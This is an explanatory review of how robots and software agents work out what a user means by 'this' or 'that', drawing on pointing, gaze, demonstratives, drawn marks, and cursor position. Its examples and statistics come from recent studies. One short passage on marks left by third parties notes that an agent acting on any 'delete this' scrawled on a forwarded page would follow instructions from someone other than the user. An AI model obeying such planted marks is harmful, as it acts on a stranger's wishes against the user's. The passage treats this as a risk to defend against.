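Japanese demonstratives distinguish location more finely than English ones. The ko-series, such as "kore", refers to things near the speaker, the so-series, such as "sore", to things near the listener, and the a-series, such as "are", to things far from both. *Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) represents each series as a three-dimensional Gaussian, a region of space in which the probability is highest at the centre and falls with distance. The ko-region is centred on the user's wrist, the so-region on the robot, and the a-region on "the tip of the pointer", which presumably means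 a point further along the pointing line. For each object, the system multiplies the region's value at that object's position by one probability for the pointing direction and another for the rest of the words.

Suppose one cup is 0.5 m from the user's wrist and 2 m from the robot, and a second cup on the same line is 2 m from the wrist and 0.5 m from the robot. If each region has a spread of one metre, "kore" favours the cup near the user by exp(−0.125) to exp(−2), or about 6.5 to 1. "Sore" favours the cup near the robot by the same ratio.

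English demonstratives give an agent less information about an object's distance. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) asked 100 native speakers how likely it was that "this" or "that" referred to objects at four distances from the speaker. Ratings for "this" fell sharply with distance. Ratings for "that" were highest for far objects but differed little between middle and far ones. Gradual regions therefore suit English too, but the region for "that" should be much flatter than the one for "this", so that hearing "that" changes the agent's belief less.

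Demonstratives such as "this" and "that" indicate the distance of the thing the user points at, even if the user means something else, as with the sample plates in Nunberg's shop. An agent should therefore use the demonstrative to find the thing pointed at, and only then consider whether the user means a different thing.

*Public Evaluation on Potential Social Impacts of Fully Autonomous Cybernetic Avatars* (2025) describes a public demonstration in which a robot similarly multiplied three probabilities, for the pointing direction, the demonstrative and the categories of objects in the room. To make sure the demonstration worked, the team prepared the user's pose and words beforehand and recorded the objects' locations by hand. Obtaining good probabilities in a busy room is harder than multiplying them.

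### Where the user is looking

Gaze is most useful when the words fit several objects. *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (2025) found that gaze helped a robot rule out objects that looked like the target or fitted the same description. People may also use gaze this way. Oyama and colleagues suggest that human listeners did better than their system partly because the listeners could see where the speaker was looking.

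An eye tracker can measure gaze so precisely that a designer may give it too much weight. In *Mixed Reality as a Bidirectional Communication Interface for Human-Robot Interaction*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues gave gaze a spread of 0.02 radians (about 1.1°) and pointing a spread of 0.06 radians (about 3.4°). If the two cups are 10° apart from where the user stands, one look straight at a cup would favour it by more than a quadrillion to one, which no gesture or description could outweigh.

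But people look at many things they don't want, such as when they check for obstacles, compare similar objects or glance at the robot. A precise tracker can identify which cup the user is looking at, but the robot also needs to know how often users look at the cup they mean. Suppose they do so 70% of the time and look at the other cup 30% of the time. A look at the left cup then favours it by 7 to 3. In the example, this would raise its probability from 0.40 to 0.61.

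In *Augmenting speech transcripts of VR recordings with gaze, pointing, and visual context*, Bovo, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2025) found that pointing predicted the target better than gaze did. They recorded six pairs of people discussing the design of a virtual apartment, and counted gaze or pointing only when it stayed on something for a while. Adding both to the transcript made a GPT model 26.5% more accurate at working out what words such as "this" referred to. The participants pointed with a virtual laser, which is much more exact than a bare hand, so gaze might compare better in an ordinary room.

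The agent's own behaviour can also attract the user's gaze. Rosen and colleagues' robot ignores gaze for one second after it asks about an object, because people tend to look at whatever the robot has just mentioned. Without that pause, the robot could treat a glance prompted by its own question as evidence that its guess was right.

### Why the user chose these words

A listener can learn something from what a speaker could have said but didn't. Suppose a table holds a white cup, a white bowl and a blue cup, and the user says "the white one". The phrase literally fits both the white cup and the white bowl. But a user who wanted the bowl could have said "the bowl", which fits only one object. No single word picks out the white cup, so the user more likely wants the white cup than the bowl.

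Rosen and colleagues build this reasoning into the likelihood of the words, following a model by Goodman and Stuhlmüller. They calculate L, the probability that a literal-minded listener would identify the right object from a given phrase. They assume that the speaker chooses each phrase with a probability proportional to exp(θL), where θ sets how carefully the speaker chooses. The speaker picks phrases at random when θ = 0 and almost always picks the clearest one when θ is large.

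They set θ to 15, which assumes that speakers choose their words very carefully. If the user in the example has to choose one of the words "white", "blue", "cup" and "bowl", their model puts the odds at more than 500 to 1 for the white cup over the bowl. With θ = 2, the odds are only about three to two. Someone with their hands full may say the first word that comes to mind, so the lower value seems safer unless the designer has measured how a particular group of users speaks.

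The model also calls for caution when the user is pointing, because it assumes that the speaker chooses words for a listener who hears only the words. Someone pointing straight at the bowl has little need to say "bowl". If they say "white" instead, a robot that treats the word as a careful choice would count it as evidence against the object they are pointing at. A better model would assume that the speaker chooses the gesture and the words together, but it would need data on how people trade one off against the other.

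### Searching with good and bad instructions

He and colleagues tested their fusion rule in simulated searches. A robot moved around grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 or 20 × 20 cells containing a target, other objects and obstacles. At each step it could move, look or declare that it had found the target. It planned by simulating possible sequences of actions. The researchers ran ten trials per condition across five environments, two of which they had made especially ambiguous.

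| Instruction | Success | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gesture and words | 89% | 77 |
| Words alone | 71% | 96 |
| Gesture alone | 62% | 123 |
| Neither | 48% | 162 |
| Wrong gesture | 17% | 91 |
| Wrong words | 9% | 96 |
| Conflicting gesture and words | 2% | 59 |

The robot could succeed without an instruction because its simulated camera could detect the target, though not reliably. With both channels, it succeeded more often and took less than half as many steps. The advantage was greatest in the large, ambiguous environments, where one channel alone often left too many possibilities.

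Bad instructions did far more harm than missing ones. A robot that ignored its user would have succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 17% for one that trusted a wrong gesture. When the gesture and words conflicted, the robot almost always failed, and it answered in fewer steps on average than when both were right. The number of steps varied too much to conclude much from that difference, but the conflict clearly didn't slow the robot down.

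The 2% figure needs some care because He and colleagues don't explain how they made the inputs conflict. Success was lower than with a wrong gesture or wrong words alone, so perhaps neither input favoured the target in many of these trials. The robot also couldn't ask the user anything, so the experiment shows what happens when an agent has to act without clarification.

### Channels that make the same mistake

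With every weight set to 1, the multiplication rule is correct only if the channels are conditionally independent, meaning that once the target is fixed, an error in one channel doesn't make an error in another more likely. Lu and colleagues, Rosen and colleagues, and He and colleagues all make this assumption, and He and colleagues list it among the limitations of their system.

The assumption often fails because channels share components. In Oyama and colleagues' system, the user's wrist sets both the pointing direction and the centre of the ko-region. If the pose software misplaces the wrist, both channels can shift towards the same wrong object, and the robot will count this as two pieces of evidence. If the detector misses an object, that also causes errors in both channels.

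This makes the robot overconfident. Suppose it estimates the direction of the user's head and arm from the same faulty pose, and the two estimates always agree. Each favours the left cup by about 2.7 to 1, so together they appear to favour it by 7.4 to 1. The robot's belief in the left cup rises from 0.73 to 0.88, although it has learned nothing new. A weight of 0.5 on each channel brings the belief back to 0.73. Most real channels overlap only partly, so their weights should be between 0.5 and 1, and the designer has to find them by checking the robot's confidence against recorded instructions.

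In a further test, He and colleagues placed three identical red cups among five objects and had the robot look ten times without moving. They measured entropy, which falls as the robot's belief concentrates on fewer possibilities. Entropy fell by 61% with a gesture and words, 41% with a gesture alone and 34% with words alone. The gesture reduced entropy more than the words did because a description can't distinguish identical cups. But if the user gave each instruction only once, some of the drop probably came from counting the same evidence at every look. Entropy also falls when the robot becomes sure of the wrong cup, so a confident belief isn't enough to show that it has identified the right one.

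### Channels that disagree

In the example of the empty cup, disagreement between the gesture and the words lowered the robot's confidence, but the multiplication rule doesn't always have this effect. If the gesture favours the left cup by 999 to 1 and the words favour the right one by 99 to 1, the rule gives the left cup a probability of 0.91. Yet at least one channel is almost certainly badly wrong, and the robot has no good reason to think it is the words.

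The robot can allow for this by assuming that any channel sometimes fails completely. Suppose each fails 5% of the time, through a misheard word or a misread pose, and that a failed channel favours neither cup. The gesture then favours the left cup by only about 38 to 1, and the words favour the right one by about 28 to 1. The robot's belief in the left cup drops to 0.57, so it is properly unsure when the channels conflict. If both had favoured the left cup, its belief would still have been about 0.999, so the change makes very little difference when they agree.

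Xie and Alanwar describe something similar in human perception. When two signals disagree, the brain combines them less if they seem unlikely to come from the same source. For example, a loud noise from the left and a flash from the right may be separate events.

For an agent, the mismatch is also a clue about what went wrong. If a user points at a cup and says "plate", the robot may have misheard the word or missed a plate behind the cup, or the user may be using deferred reference. Adjusting the weights won't show which of these is true. The robot can first look again, which requires nothing from the user. If the mismatch remains, it can ask the user.

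Yeon and colleagues' system doesn't do this. If no object appears on both its gesture list and its word list, it picks the object that best matches the words. The robot in Constantin, Eyiokur and colleagues' *Interactive Multimodal Robot Dialog Using Pointing Gesture Recognition* handles the same situation better. When the user names something that isn't among the objects along the pointing line, it lists the objects it does see there and asks the user to point exactly at the thing they named. The list helps the user work out whether the robot misheard the word or misread the gesture.

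## Reading circles, arrows and sketches

When a user draws on a photograph, document or screen, the agent doesn't have to estimate a pointing direction, but it still has to work out what the mark is for. Someone who circles a chair in a photograph may want a program to recolour, remove or move it, or may only want to show a friend which chair they like.

### One mark, several meanings

A circle often selects something for a further action. It can also add emphasis, as when a teacher circles a word on a slide, in which case the circle should stay in the finished document. A circle with a cross or scribble through it usually means the user wants the circled content removed.

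Arrows vary in meaning at least as much. *VibeEdit* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an image editor in which an arrow from a red circle to a green one moves an object from the first place to the second. In one task in *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), a benchmark for image editors, each arrow comes with a written instruction and the location of the object to edit, so the arrow itself doesn't mean that the object should move. The best clue is often what lies at the arrow's two ends. An arrow from a written note to an object is probably a label, and one from an object to an empty space probably means the object should move there.

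A rough sketch may specify an exact shape or only suggest one. A user who draws a wobbly rectangle on a wall and writes "window" presumably wants straight sides, but a user who sketches a new hairstyle may care about every curve. *ScribbleEdit* (Ren, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier sketch-guided image generators mostly treated drawn lines as constraints on shape. Given the wobbly rectangle, such a generator would tend to produce a crooked window.

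Ren and colleagues tested whether image-editing models can tell five drawn instructions apart: remove, move, flip, enlarge and shrink. They marked 250 pictures by hand, 50 for each operation, and gave the models only a fixed prompt that explained the marks. A classifier then compared each picture before and after editing to identify which operation the model had performed. The best of seven existing models, Google's Nano Banana, performed the intended operation 32.9% of the time, compared with 20% for a model that always performed the same operation.

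Some of the models came close to doing that. Nano Banana scored 100% on removal but 4% on moving, and OmniGen2 scored 96% on shrinking but no more than 10% on anything else. The 100% is doubtful, because Ren and colleagues think Nano Banana often changed the picture more or less at random and the classifier counted the result as a removal.

Describing each mark in the prompt made little difference, but training helped a great deal. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples raised OmniGen2's score from 22.4% to 66.0%. Adding a component that sorts the mark into one of the five operations and passes the result to the editor raised it to 93.6%. Models trained on a single operation, which never had to tell marks apart, averaged 96.0%. So most of the difficulty was in reading the mark rather than in the editing. All seven existing models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help.

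Other tests of editors have had similar results. In *How Well Do Models Follow Visual Instructions?*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on drawn instructions at three levels of difficulty. Proprietary models did better than open ones, but even the strongest did much worse as the instructions got harder.

Zhao and colleagues tested six publicly available image editors both on marked-up pictures with short notes and on clean pictures with detailed written instructions. All six did better with the written instructions. Qwen-Image-Edit, for example, passed 62.5% of the checks on its edits with written instructions and 19.8% with marks. Typical mistakes with marks were leaving them in the finished picture, editing the wrong one of several similar objects, and putting a moved object in the wrong place. VibeEdit, which is Qwen-Image-Edit with further training on marked-up pictures,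 passed 79.9%.

A couple of words can make a mark much easier to follow. Zhao and colleagues trained four versions of their editor to remove objects, each with a different way of marking them. The editor scored 58.4% with a circled X and 55.4% with a circled scribble. Writing "remove it" next to the mark raised these scores to 78.9% and 81.4%. The words probably helped because the underlying model already knew how to follow written instructions. They can't have helped by ruling out other operations the editor had learned from marks, since all four versions had trained only on removals.

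### Marks that belong to the picture

Some marks aren't instructions to the agent. Maps have printed arrows, diagrams contain circles, and a screenshot may already have a red ring that a colleague drew. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) describes how to add marks like these to test questions as distractions. In one example, a red oval surrounds the number 205 in a sum, with the label "= 200 + 5" below it. The label is true, but a model that treats it as a hint may be distracted from the actual question.

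An agent that acts on every mark it sees will follow instructions from anyone who can draw on the page. If a user forwards a contract on which someone else has circled a clause and written "delete this", the user may only want a summary.

The simplest protection is to keep the user's marks in a separate layer, so that the agent knows which lines the user has just drawn. This can also improve the editing. In VibeEdit, one component interprets the marked-up picture and another prepares material for generating the new one. The editor scored 67.8% when the second component received the clean picture and the marks separately, compared with 58.6% when it received only the marked-up picture.

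A flattened screenshot has no separate layer for marks. The agent can look for an earlier copy without them, or for words such as "the circled one" that show the user is referring to the marks. If neither exists, the agent should treat an old-looking ring as part of the picture until the user indicates otherwise.

### How much a mark covers

After working out what a mark is for, the agent has to decide how much the mark covers. A loop normally refers to what it encloses, and a line through a word refers to what it touches. An underline refers to the text just above it, even if the two don't touch. The agent therefore needs to recognise the type of mark before it measures overlap.

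Suppose a user draws a loose loop around 8,000 square pixels of a screen and says "delete". The loop contains all of a 60 × 60 pixel folder icon and a quarter of a file icon of the same size. The folder has a padlock badge of 300 square pixels, and both icons sit in a window of 500,000 square pixels.

For each candidate, the agent can calculate the share of the candidate that lies inside the loop and the share of the loop that the candidate fills. Multiplying the two gives a score, and dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives a rough probability that the user meant that candidate.

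| Candidate | Enclosed share | Fill share | Score | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folder | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.450 | 67% |
| Folder and file | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.141 | 21% |
| Padlock badge | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.038 | 6% |
| File | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.028 | 4% |
| Window | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.016 | 2% |

The agent needs both shares because it can't distinguish the folder from its badge using the enclosed share alone, since both are completely inside, and it would choose the window if it used only the fill share.

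For the pair, the table uses the enclosed share of the less enclosed icon. Pooling the two icons' areas would give an enclosed share of 0.63 and raise the belief in "both" to 40%. That seems too high, because a user who wanted the file would be unlikely to leave three-quarters of it outside. Under the table's rule, "both" becomes more likely than the folder alone once about 62% of the file is inside.

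If the loop were twice as large but caught no more of either icon, the scores for the icons and the badge would all halve, so their order relative to each other would stay the same. The window's score would double, which makes sense because a very loose loop is more likely to refer to a region than to an object.

These scores are not calibrated probabilities, so a designer should check them against loops that people have drawn around known targets. The rule tends to give the highest score to whatever fills the loop best, but people leave space around the things they circle. In VibeEdit's training data, the program draws each circle with a margin of 0.25 to 0.45 times the object's radius, so a round object fills only 48% to 64% of its circle. Zhao and colleagues chose those margins, so real users may draw more tightly or loosely.

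The user's words can easily change the result. If the user says "delete these", and the plural is ten times as likely when they mean the pair as when they mean any single item, the probability that they mean both rises from 21% to about 73%.

The requested action also affects what a circle refers to. Users can only delete whole files, so for deletion the agent should choose between whole icons. If the user circles part of a photograph and says "blur this", the target may be the region itself, even if the loop cuts through an object. The target can also extend beyond the loop, as when a user circles a face and says "move him to the left" but wants the whole person moved.

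Benchmarks differ in how strictly they treat the edge of a mark. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* requires an edit to fall strictly within the marked region or in the stated relation to it. The checks for VibeEdit treat the region as approximate and let an object extend slightly past it if the object's main body is inside. An editing model trained to satisfy the stricter rule might cut off part of an object that the user circled carelessly.

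Deferred reference also makes marks on charts and documents harder to interpret. *Charts Are Not Images* (2025) includes test charts with a thin red circle around exactly one bar, slice or point, and a written instruction that refers to it. In everyday use, a ring around one blue bar could mean that bar, every blue bar, or the spreadsheet number that the bar represents. If the instruction is to delete it, erasing the bar's pixels would leave a gap above its label, while deleting the number would make the software redraw the chart.

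### Drawing for robots

Robots need drawings that give positions as well as meanings. *Robotic Visual Instruction* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes a small set of marks for controlling a robot arm. The user draws them with a stylus on a picture of the scene. An arrow's tail shows where to grasp an object, its shaft shows the path, and its head shows where to finish. The centre of a circle marks the point to grasp or press, or the point to turn something around. The robot follows green marks first, then blue, then pink, so one picture can hold an instruction such as "open the bottom drawer, then put the clothes inside".

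A multimodal model identifies the task from the marked picture and writes a short program for each step. A separate small detector finds the start, bends and end of each arrow, and a depth camera converts these points into positions in the room. On four test tasks, this detector was off by 7 to 19 pixels on average, while general-purpose detectors were off by more than 50.

In tests on real robot arms, with eight tasks tried ten times each, the best version of the drawing system succeeded in 87.5% of trials. CoPa, which takes instructions in words, succeeded in 45%. On a task that required the arm to follow a particular path, CoPa failed every time, while the drawing system succeeded in 60% or 70% of trials, depending on the model. Drawing should help most with tasks like this, because a path is hard to describe in words.

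The best version used LLaVA-13B, a fairly small model fine-tuned on 15,000 examples. Its written account of the task and plan was right in only 38% of cases, far below the robot's success rate. Li and colleagues explain that mistakes about what is in the scene don't affect the program, which takes its positions from the marks. A user who checked only the written account might therefore cancel a correct action.

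A robot can still fail when its target is marked perfectly. In *Continuous Conditioning of VLAs with Augmenting EMG and Visual Task Descriptors*, Staley, Pyles and colleagues (2026) coloured the target green and its destination blue in a simulated kitchen, and told the robot only to pick up the object and place it. The simulator applied the colouring, which followed the object as it moved, unlike a hand-drawn circle. Compared with a full description in words, this raised the success rate from 27% to 31% across 16 tasks, and from 11% to only 20% in cluttered scenes.

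### What a flat drawing leaves out

A drawn path has no depth. A depth camera can find the cup under an arrow's tail, but the middle of the arrow usually crosses empty air, where the camera measures the distance to the table or wall behind the arrow. The user may want the arm to pass well above the table.

Mehta, Nemlekar and colleagues (2025), in *L2D2*, studied this problem for drawings that teach a robot a task by example. They measure the information lost as

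loss = Var(z) / (Var(x) + Var(y) + Var(z))

Here z is distance along the camera's line of sight, x and y are the two directions across the picture, and Var is the variance of the robot hand's position in each direction. Suppose the hand's position has a standard deviation of 30 cm from left to right, 20 cm from front to back and 10 cm up and down, which gives variances of 900, 400 and 100 cm². A camera looking straight down loses 100/1,400 of the total variance, or about 7%. One looking from the front loses 29%, and one from the side loses 64%.

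The best camera position therefore looks along the direction in which the hand moves least. However, the formula treats all movement as equally important, when some movement matters more. With the camera overhead, the missing 7% is height, which determines whether the gripper closes around a cup or above it.

L2D2 recovers depth with a neural network that learns which position in the room usually corresponds to each point in the picture. The user sets the gripper's rotation with sliders and chooses where it opens and closes with buttons. A drawing also doesn't show how objects respond. If the robot drops a cube on the way to a basket, the drawn path still leads to the basket rather than back to the cube. The user therefore adds a few physical demonstrations, guiding the arm through the task or correcting it when it goes wrong.

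In tests of lifting a cube and pushing a bowl, 50 drawings combined with 10 physical demonstrations worked about as well as 60 physical demonstrations, and better than drawings alone. With only ten trials per task, the tests could have missed a moderate difference. Mehta and colleagues then had 12 people who had never used the drawing tools teach two tasks after practising each method for five minutes. Drawing took significantly less time than steering the arm with a joystick, and two-thirds of the participants preferred it. They had more trouble with two earlier drawing methods. In one, they had to specify the height of points along the path, which they found unclear. In the other, they had to draw the same path from two viewpoints, and the two drawings often didn't match.

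### Fixed marks or free drawing

*Robotic Visual Instruction* has users learn a fixed set of marks. *AnyUser* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead lets people draw freely on a photograph of a room, with or without a few words, to tell a household robot where to clean. The system cuts each stroke wherever it turns by more than 30° or runs more than about half a metre. It then assigns each piece one of seven actions: go forward, turn 45° or 90° in either direction, check under something, or cover an area.

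The system chose and carried out about 84% of single steps successfully. It completed 74.6% of tasks whose drawings had at most two corners, but only 46.7% of those with six or more. A drawing with six corners has at least seven pieces, and if each had an independent 84% chance of success, all seven would succeed only about 30% of the time. The system did better than that, probably because a task could count as complete even if the robot strayed a little from the drawn path. When the researchers also required the robot to stay close to the path, the completion rate for long tasks fell to 33.5%.

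Users seem to find free drawing easy. Among participants aged 65 or over, 92% specified a cleaning task within three attempts by drawing, compared with 48% using a conventional tablet interface with menus and buttons. This result doesn't show whether people would do better with free drawing or with a few fixed marks.

AnyUser also has a fixed vocabulary, but users don't see it. They may draw anything, and the system has to fit the drawing into seven actions. For instance, they can outline an area for the robot to avoid, but none of the actions means "keep out". If the robot takes the outline for an area to cover, it will do the opposite of what the user asked. The three systems also treat the same marks quite differently.

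| | VibeEdit | Robotic Visual Instruction | AnyUser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | Edit here, as the note says | Grasp, press or turn here | Clean or avoid this area |
| Arrow or line | Move the object | Move the object along this path | Travel along this path |
| Shape of the line | Only the two ends matter | The arm follows the bends | Bends become turns of 45° or 90° |

The meaning of colours also varies between systems. Green marks the destination in VibeEdit, the first step in *Robotic Visual Instruction* and the target in the experiment by Staley and colleagues. Someone who learned one system would make mistakes with the others.

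A fixed vocabulary of marks can tolerate some variation in color and handwriting. VibeEdit was trained on red marks, but switching to blue or yellow lowered its score by at most 0.6 points. Training with many typefaces also helped it read real handwriting. When people wrote their own notes and compared the results, their ratings implied they would prefer the version trained on many typefaces about 79% of the time.

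Neater drawing doesn't reliably help models understand marks. Li and colleagues compared casual hand-drawn marks with tidier ones made from standard circles and triangles. Average comprehension rose from 74% to 80% with the tidier marks, and they concluded that this style works better. But only GPT-4o improved, from 57% to 97%. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 70% to 53%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 97% to 90%. All three models are now old, but the result suggests that designers should test drawing styles on the model their agent will use before asking users to draw more carefully.

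For most agents, a sensible compromise is a handful of marks that many people already use, such as a loop for "this" and an arrow for "move it there", with a word or two to name the action. The agent can show these marks when the user first picks up the pen and still accept others. It should also learn from corrections. If a user circles a paragraph and immediately undoes the resulting deletion, the agent should stop treating that user's plain circles as requests to delete.

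## Working out what "this" means on a screen

An agent still has to choose among the nested elements under a cursor, even though it doesn't have to estimate a direction or measure a loosely drawn loop. When a user rests the cursor on a number in a spreadsheet and says "delete this", the target could be the cell, the row, the column or the whole table.

*ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, found that 12.85% of older adults' instructions contained references that depend on the current screen, such as "Add this number to the blacklist" and "Screenshot this page", compared with none of its baseline instructions. When no noun follows "this", the agent has to work out the target from where the cursor was, what lies under it and what the user wants done.

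### Catching the cursor at the right moment

Bolt's system read the cursor's position at the instant the user said "that", and recent multimodal models benefit from the same information. *Omni2Web* (Han, Xing and colleagues, 2026) collected 918 screen recordings in which people describe changes to a web page while pointing at parts of it with the cursor. A typical recording lasts about two minutes and contains 10 to 20 edits, with references such as "here" and "these two". When Gemini 3.1 Pro had only the transcript and the page's code, it identified fewer than half of the targets in 77% of the recordings.

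To test how much timing matters, Han and colleagues shifted the sound in 300 recordings by five seconds relative to the picture, so the words no longer matched the cursor movements. Scores for identifying targets fell by 18 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 21 points for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Scores for identifying the requested actions fell by only 5 and 7 points, presumably because the action is mostly in the words.

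Adding timing information had the opposite effect. Some models can't process sound, so they received a transcript and one frame per second. Marking when each instruction started and ended raised Grok 4.6's target score from 33 to 57, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 48 to 59. This is an easy improvement for any agent that gets its speech from a separate recogniser, since it only has to keep the start and end times.

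An agent also needs to remember where the cursor has been. The system in *Just Like This* (2026), which lets people create animated objects by talking, pointing and demonstrating movements, records what the user is pointing at ten times a second. It groups these records into an ordered list of what the user pointed at and for how long. The order helps with instructions like "put this next to that", where "this" and "that" refer to different things. The system treats a long pause over an object as evidence, but not proof, that the user means it, since people also pause to read or think.

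The same system keeps the last eight seconds of hand movement so it can retrieve a demonstration after the user stops speaking. For typed instructions, eight seconds could be too short. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs nine seconds for "make this paragraph shorter and friendlier". If the agent checked the saved movement only when the user pressed Enter, it would have lost the moment when the cursor was on the paragraph. When the user starts typing, the agent could instead save the latest selection and the last few places where the cursor rested.

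### From a position to a target

Once the agent has the right position, it can query the operating system for what is there. *LUMOS* (2026) describes how Windows can take a screen coordinate and return the element at or near it, along with its role (such as "button"), name, state and boundaries. The agent can then list the candidates by moving up through the containers, from the icon to the button, the toolbar and the window.

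For a click, it rarely matters which of these the agent chooses, because clicking the icon also presses the button. It matters much more when the user wants to delete, copy or change something. The verb can rule out some candidates. Suppose that, for the spreadsheet, the agent initially assigns a probability of 50% to the cell, 20% to the row, 10% to the column, 15% to the table and 5% to the window. If the user says "sort this" and the program can sort only columns and tables, the column rises to 40% and the table to 60%. "Delete this" helps much less, because it rules out only the window and raises the cell to just 53%.

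Results from *Omni2Web* fit this pattern. On average, the 15 models recovered both the target and the action in 47% of steps that involved replacing an image, 23% that involved hiding or deleting something and 16% that involved moving something. An instruction to replace an image limits the target to images, whereas users can delete or move almost anything. Moving something also requires a destination, so the verb is probably not the only reason for the difference.

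Han and colleagues' results seem to suggest that models struggle more with interpreting instructions than with carrying out edits, although the paper describes carrying out the edit as the main bottleneck when models edit pages directly. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best direct editor, found the right target but made the wrong edit in 17% of steps. It got no credit for the target in about 41%, though it may not have attempted some of those edits. On a sample of 300 recordings, it scored 90 out of 100 when given explicit written instructions and 53 when using instructions it had recovered from the recordings itself. An AI judge assigned these scores, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gap is large.

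The screen can change while the agent is working out what "this" means. If a new email arrives at the top of an inbox, every message moves down a row, and a click at the saved position deletes the wrong one. The agent should therefore save the element's identity as well as its coordinates, and look it up again just before acting. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes a set of tools for desktop agents that can reject a target as out of date. The tools read the screen again after each action that changes something, to check the result. For risky actions that affect the outside world, they treat finding the target, drafting, checking and submitting as separate steps.

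### Screenshots and element lists

An agent can find candidates for what "this" means in a screenshot or in the program's description of the screen. On a web page, this description is the page's underlying structure. In desktop software, it is usually the accessibility data that programs provide for screen readers and similar tools.

A screenshot works with any program but leaves out a lot. Liu and colleagues note that it can show the word "Send" without showing whether the word belongs to a button the user can currently press. Accessibility data can include that information and how the elements are nested. It also lets the agent press the button directly instead of clicking at a coordinate. This avoids a common mistake on high-resolution displays, where a position in the screenshot may have different coordinates on the screen.

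But accessibility data is often incomplete or inconsistent, according to Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, so they paid people to label elements by hand in about 56,000 desktop screenshots. Drawing canvases, video timelines and remote desktops may provide almost no accessibility data. If a user points at one shape in a drawing program and the data lists only "canvas", an agent that relies on that list will take the user to mean the whole drawing.

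TACTILE uses accessibility data first, then text it recognises in the screenshot, and finally the image itself. Adding it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, raised the share of Mac tasks completed within 100 steps from 41% to 50%. The gain was 10 points on tasks where the important elements had good accessibility data and 6 points where they didn't. TACTILE also adds text recognition and a check after each action, so the gain can't be attributed to accessibility data alone.

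### When the agent has to find the element itself

The cursor often identifies only one of the things an instruction refers to. If a user points at a file and says "move this to the archive", the agent still has to find the archive. Researchers use the term GUI grounding for finding the element in a graphical user interface that an instruction refers to. Most grounding models take a screenshot and an instruction, and return the coordinates of a point to click.

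Desktop screens make it difficult to work out what "this" means because they can contain many small elements. The screenshots that Feizi and colleagues labelled contained 64 elements on average and as many as 542. The average element covered 0.13% of the image, or roughly a square 51 pixels wide on a screenshot of average size.

Models sometimes find the right words on a screen but choose an element next to the correct one. In one example from *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), a model clicked the "First Name" label instead of the text box below it. In another, a model told to click "Egypt" chose the dropdown arrow beside the word. A user watching the cursor might not notice such a small miss until the text they expected failed to appear.

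Grounding models also tend to return a position even when nothing on the screen fits the instruction. *VenusBench-GD* (2025) found that models often comply with instructions that are impossible or contradict what is on the screen. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) adds a separate component that decides whether to refuse. This component refused 68.5% of impossible instructions and wrongly refused 3.3% of possible ones. The value of this trade depends on how often users ask for something that isn't there. If 50 of every 1,000 instructions were impossible, the component would correctly refuse about 34 and wrongly refuse about 31.

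### Whether grounding models know when they are wrong

A wrong click is less dangerous if the agent can tell it is unsure. *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared models' confidence with their accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of small targets in 23 professional applications. The models were overconfident both in the probabilities they assigned to their coordinates and in the confidence they stated in words.

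*SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) measures uncertainty by running the same request ten times, with some randomness, and checking how far apart the clicks land. One part of the score is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each region's share of the clicks. In a simplified example, if six clicks land on one "Exit" button and four on another, this part of the score is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. If all ten land on the same button, it is 0.

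The six models tested were fairly small, and their accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro ranged from 41% to 52%. Given one right click and one wrong one, the full score assigned more uncertainty to the wrong click 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. For the four models that provided probabilities for their coordinates, the score was only 2 to 5 percentage points better than those probabilities, but it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

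The score can also be used to limit mistakes. Wang and colleagues used part of the benchmark to find a score threshold. If the agent accepts only clicks that score below it, there is a 95% probability that the share of wrong clicks among them stays under a chosen limit. The strictest limit they report for the combined system is 34%, which would still allow about one in three accepted clicks to be wrong. One model, GTA1-7B, couldn't meet even a 42% limit. The guarantee applies only if users' requests resemble those in the benchmark.

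The method was more useful for deciding when to get a second opinion. With the 34% limit, the Holo1.5-7B model handled the clicks it was surest about and passed the rest to Gemini 3 Pro. Together they were right 58.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for Holo alone and 53.3% for Gemini alone. *GroundCascade* (2026) similarly uses disagreement, comparing a prediction from the full screen with predictions from zoomed-in views and making a fresh prediction if they still conflict.

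Repeated runs can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If it clicks the "First Name" label instead of the text field ten times out of ten, the score will show no uncertainty. The spread of clicks is also a poor guide to how much of the screen the user is referring to. All ten clicks might land on the same number in a spreadsheet even if the agent can't tell whether to delete the cell or the row. Benchmarks hide this problem because they count any click inside the target's box as correct, and a click on a cell is also inside its row and table.

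*How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026) estimates confidence in a click from how sure the model is of each digit in the coordinates, taking the digit's place into account. An error in the first digit of 1242 could move the click by a thousand pixels, while an error in the last would move it by only a few. When the agent carried out only the 5% of clicks with the highest confidence, 73.2% were right on average, up from 63.8% with a baseline measure, but that still left about a quarter of them wrong. Asking a model for the probability that its answer was true did little to separate right clicks from wrong ones.

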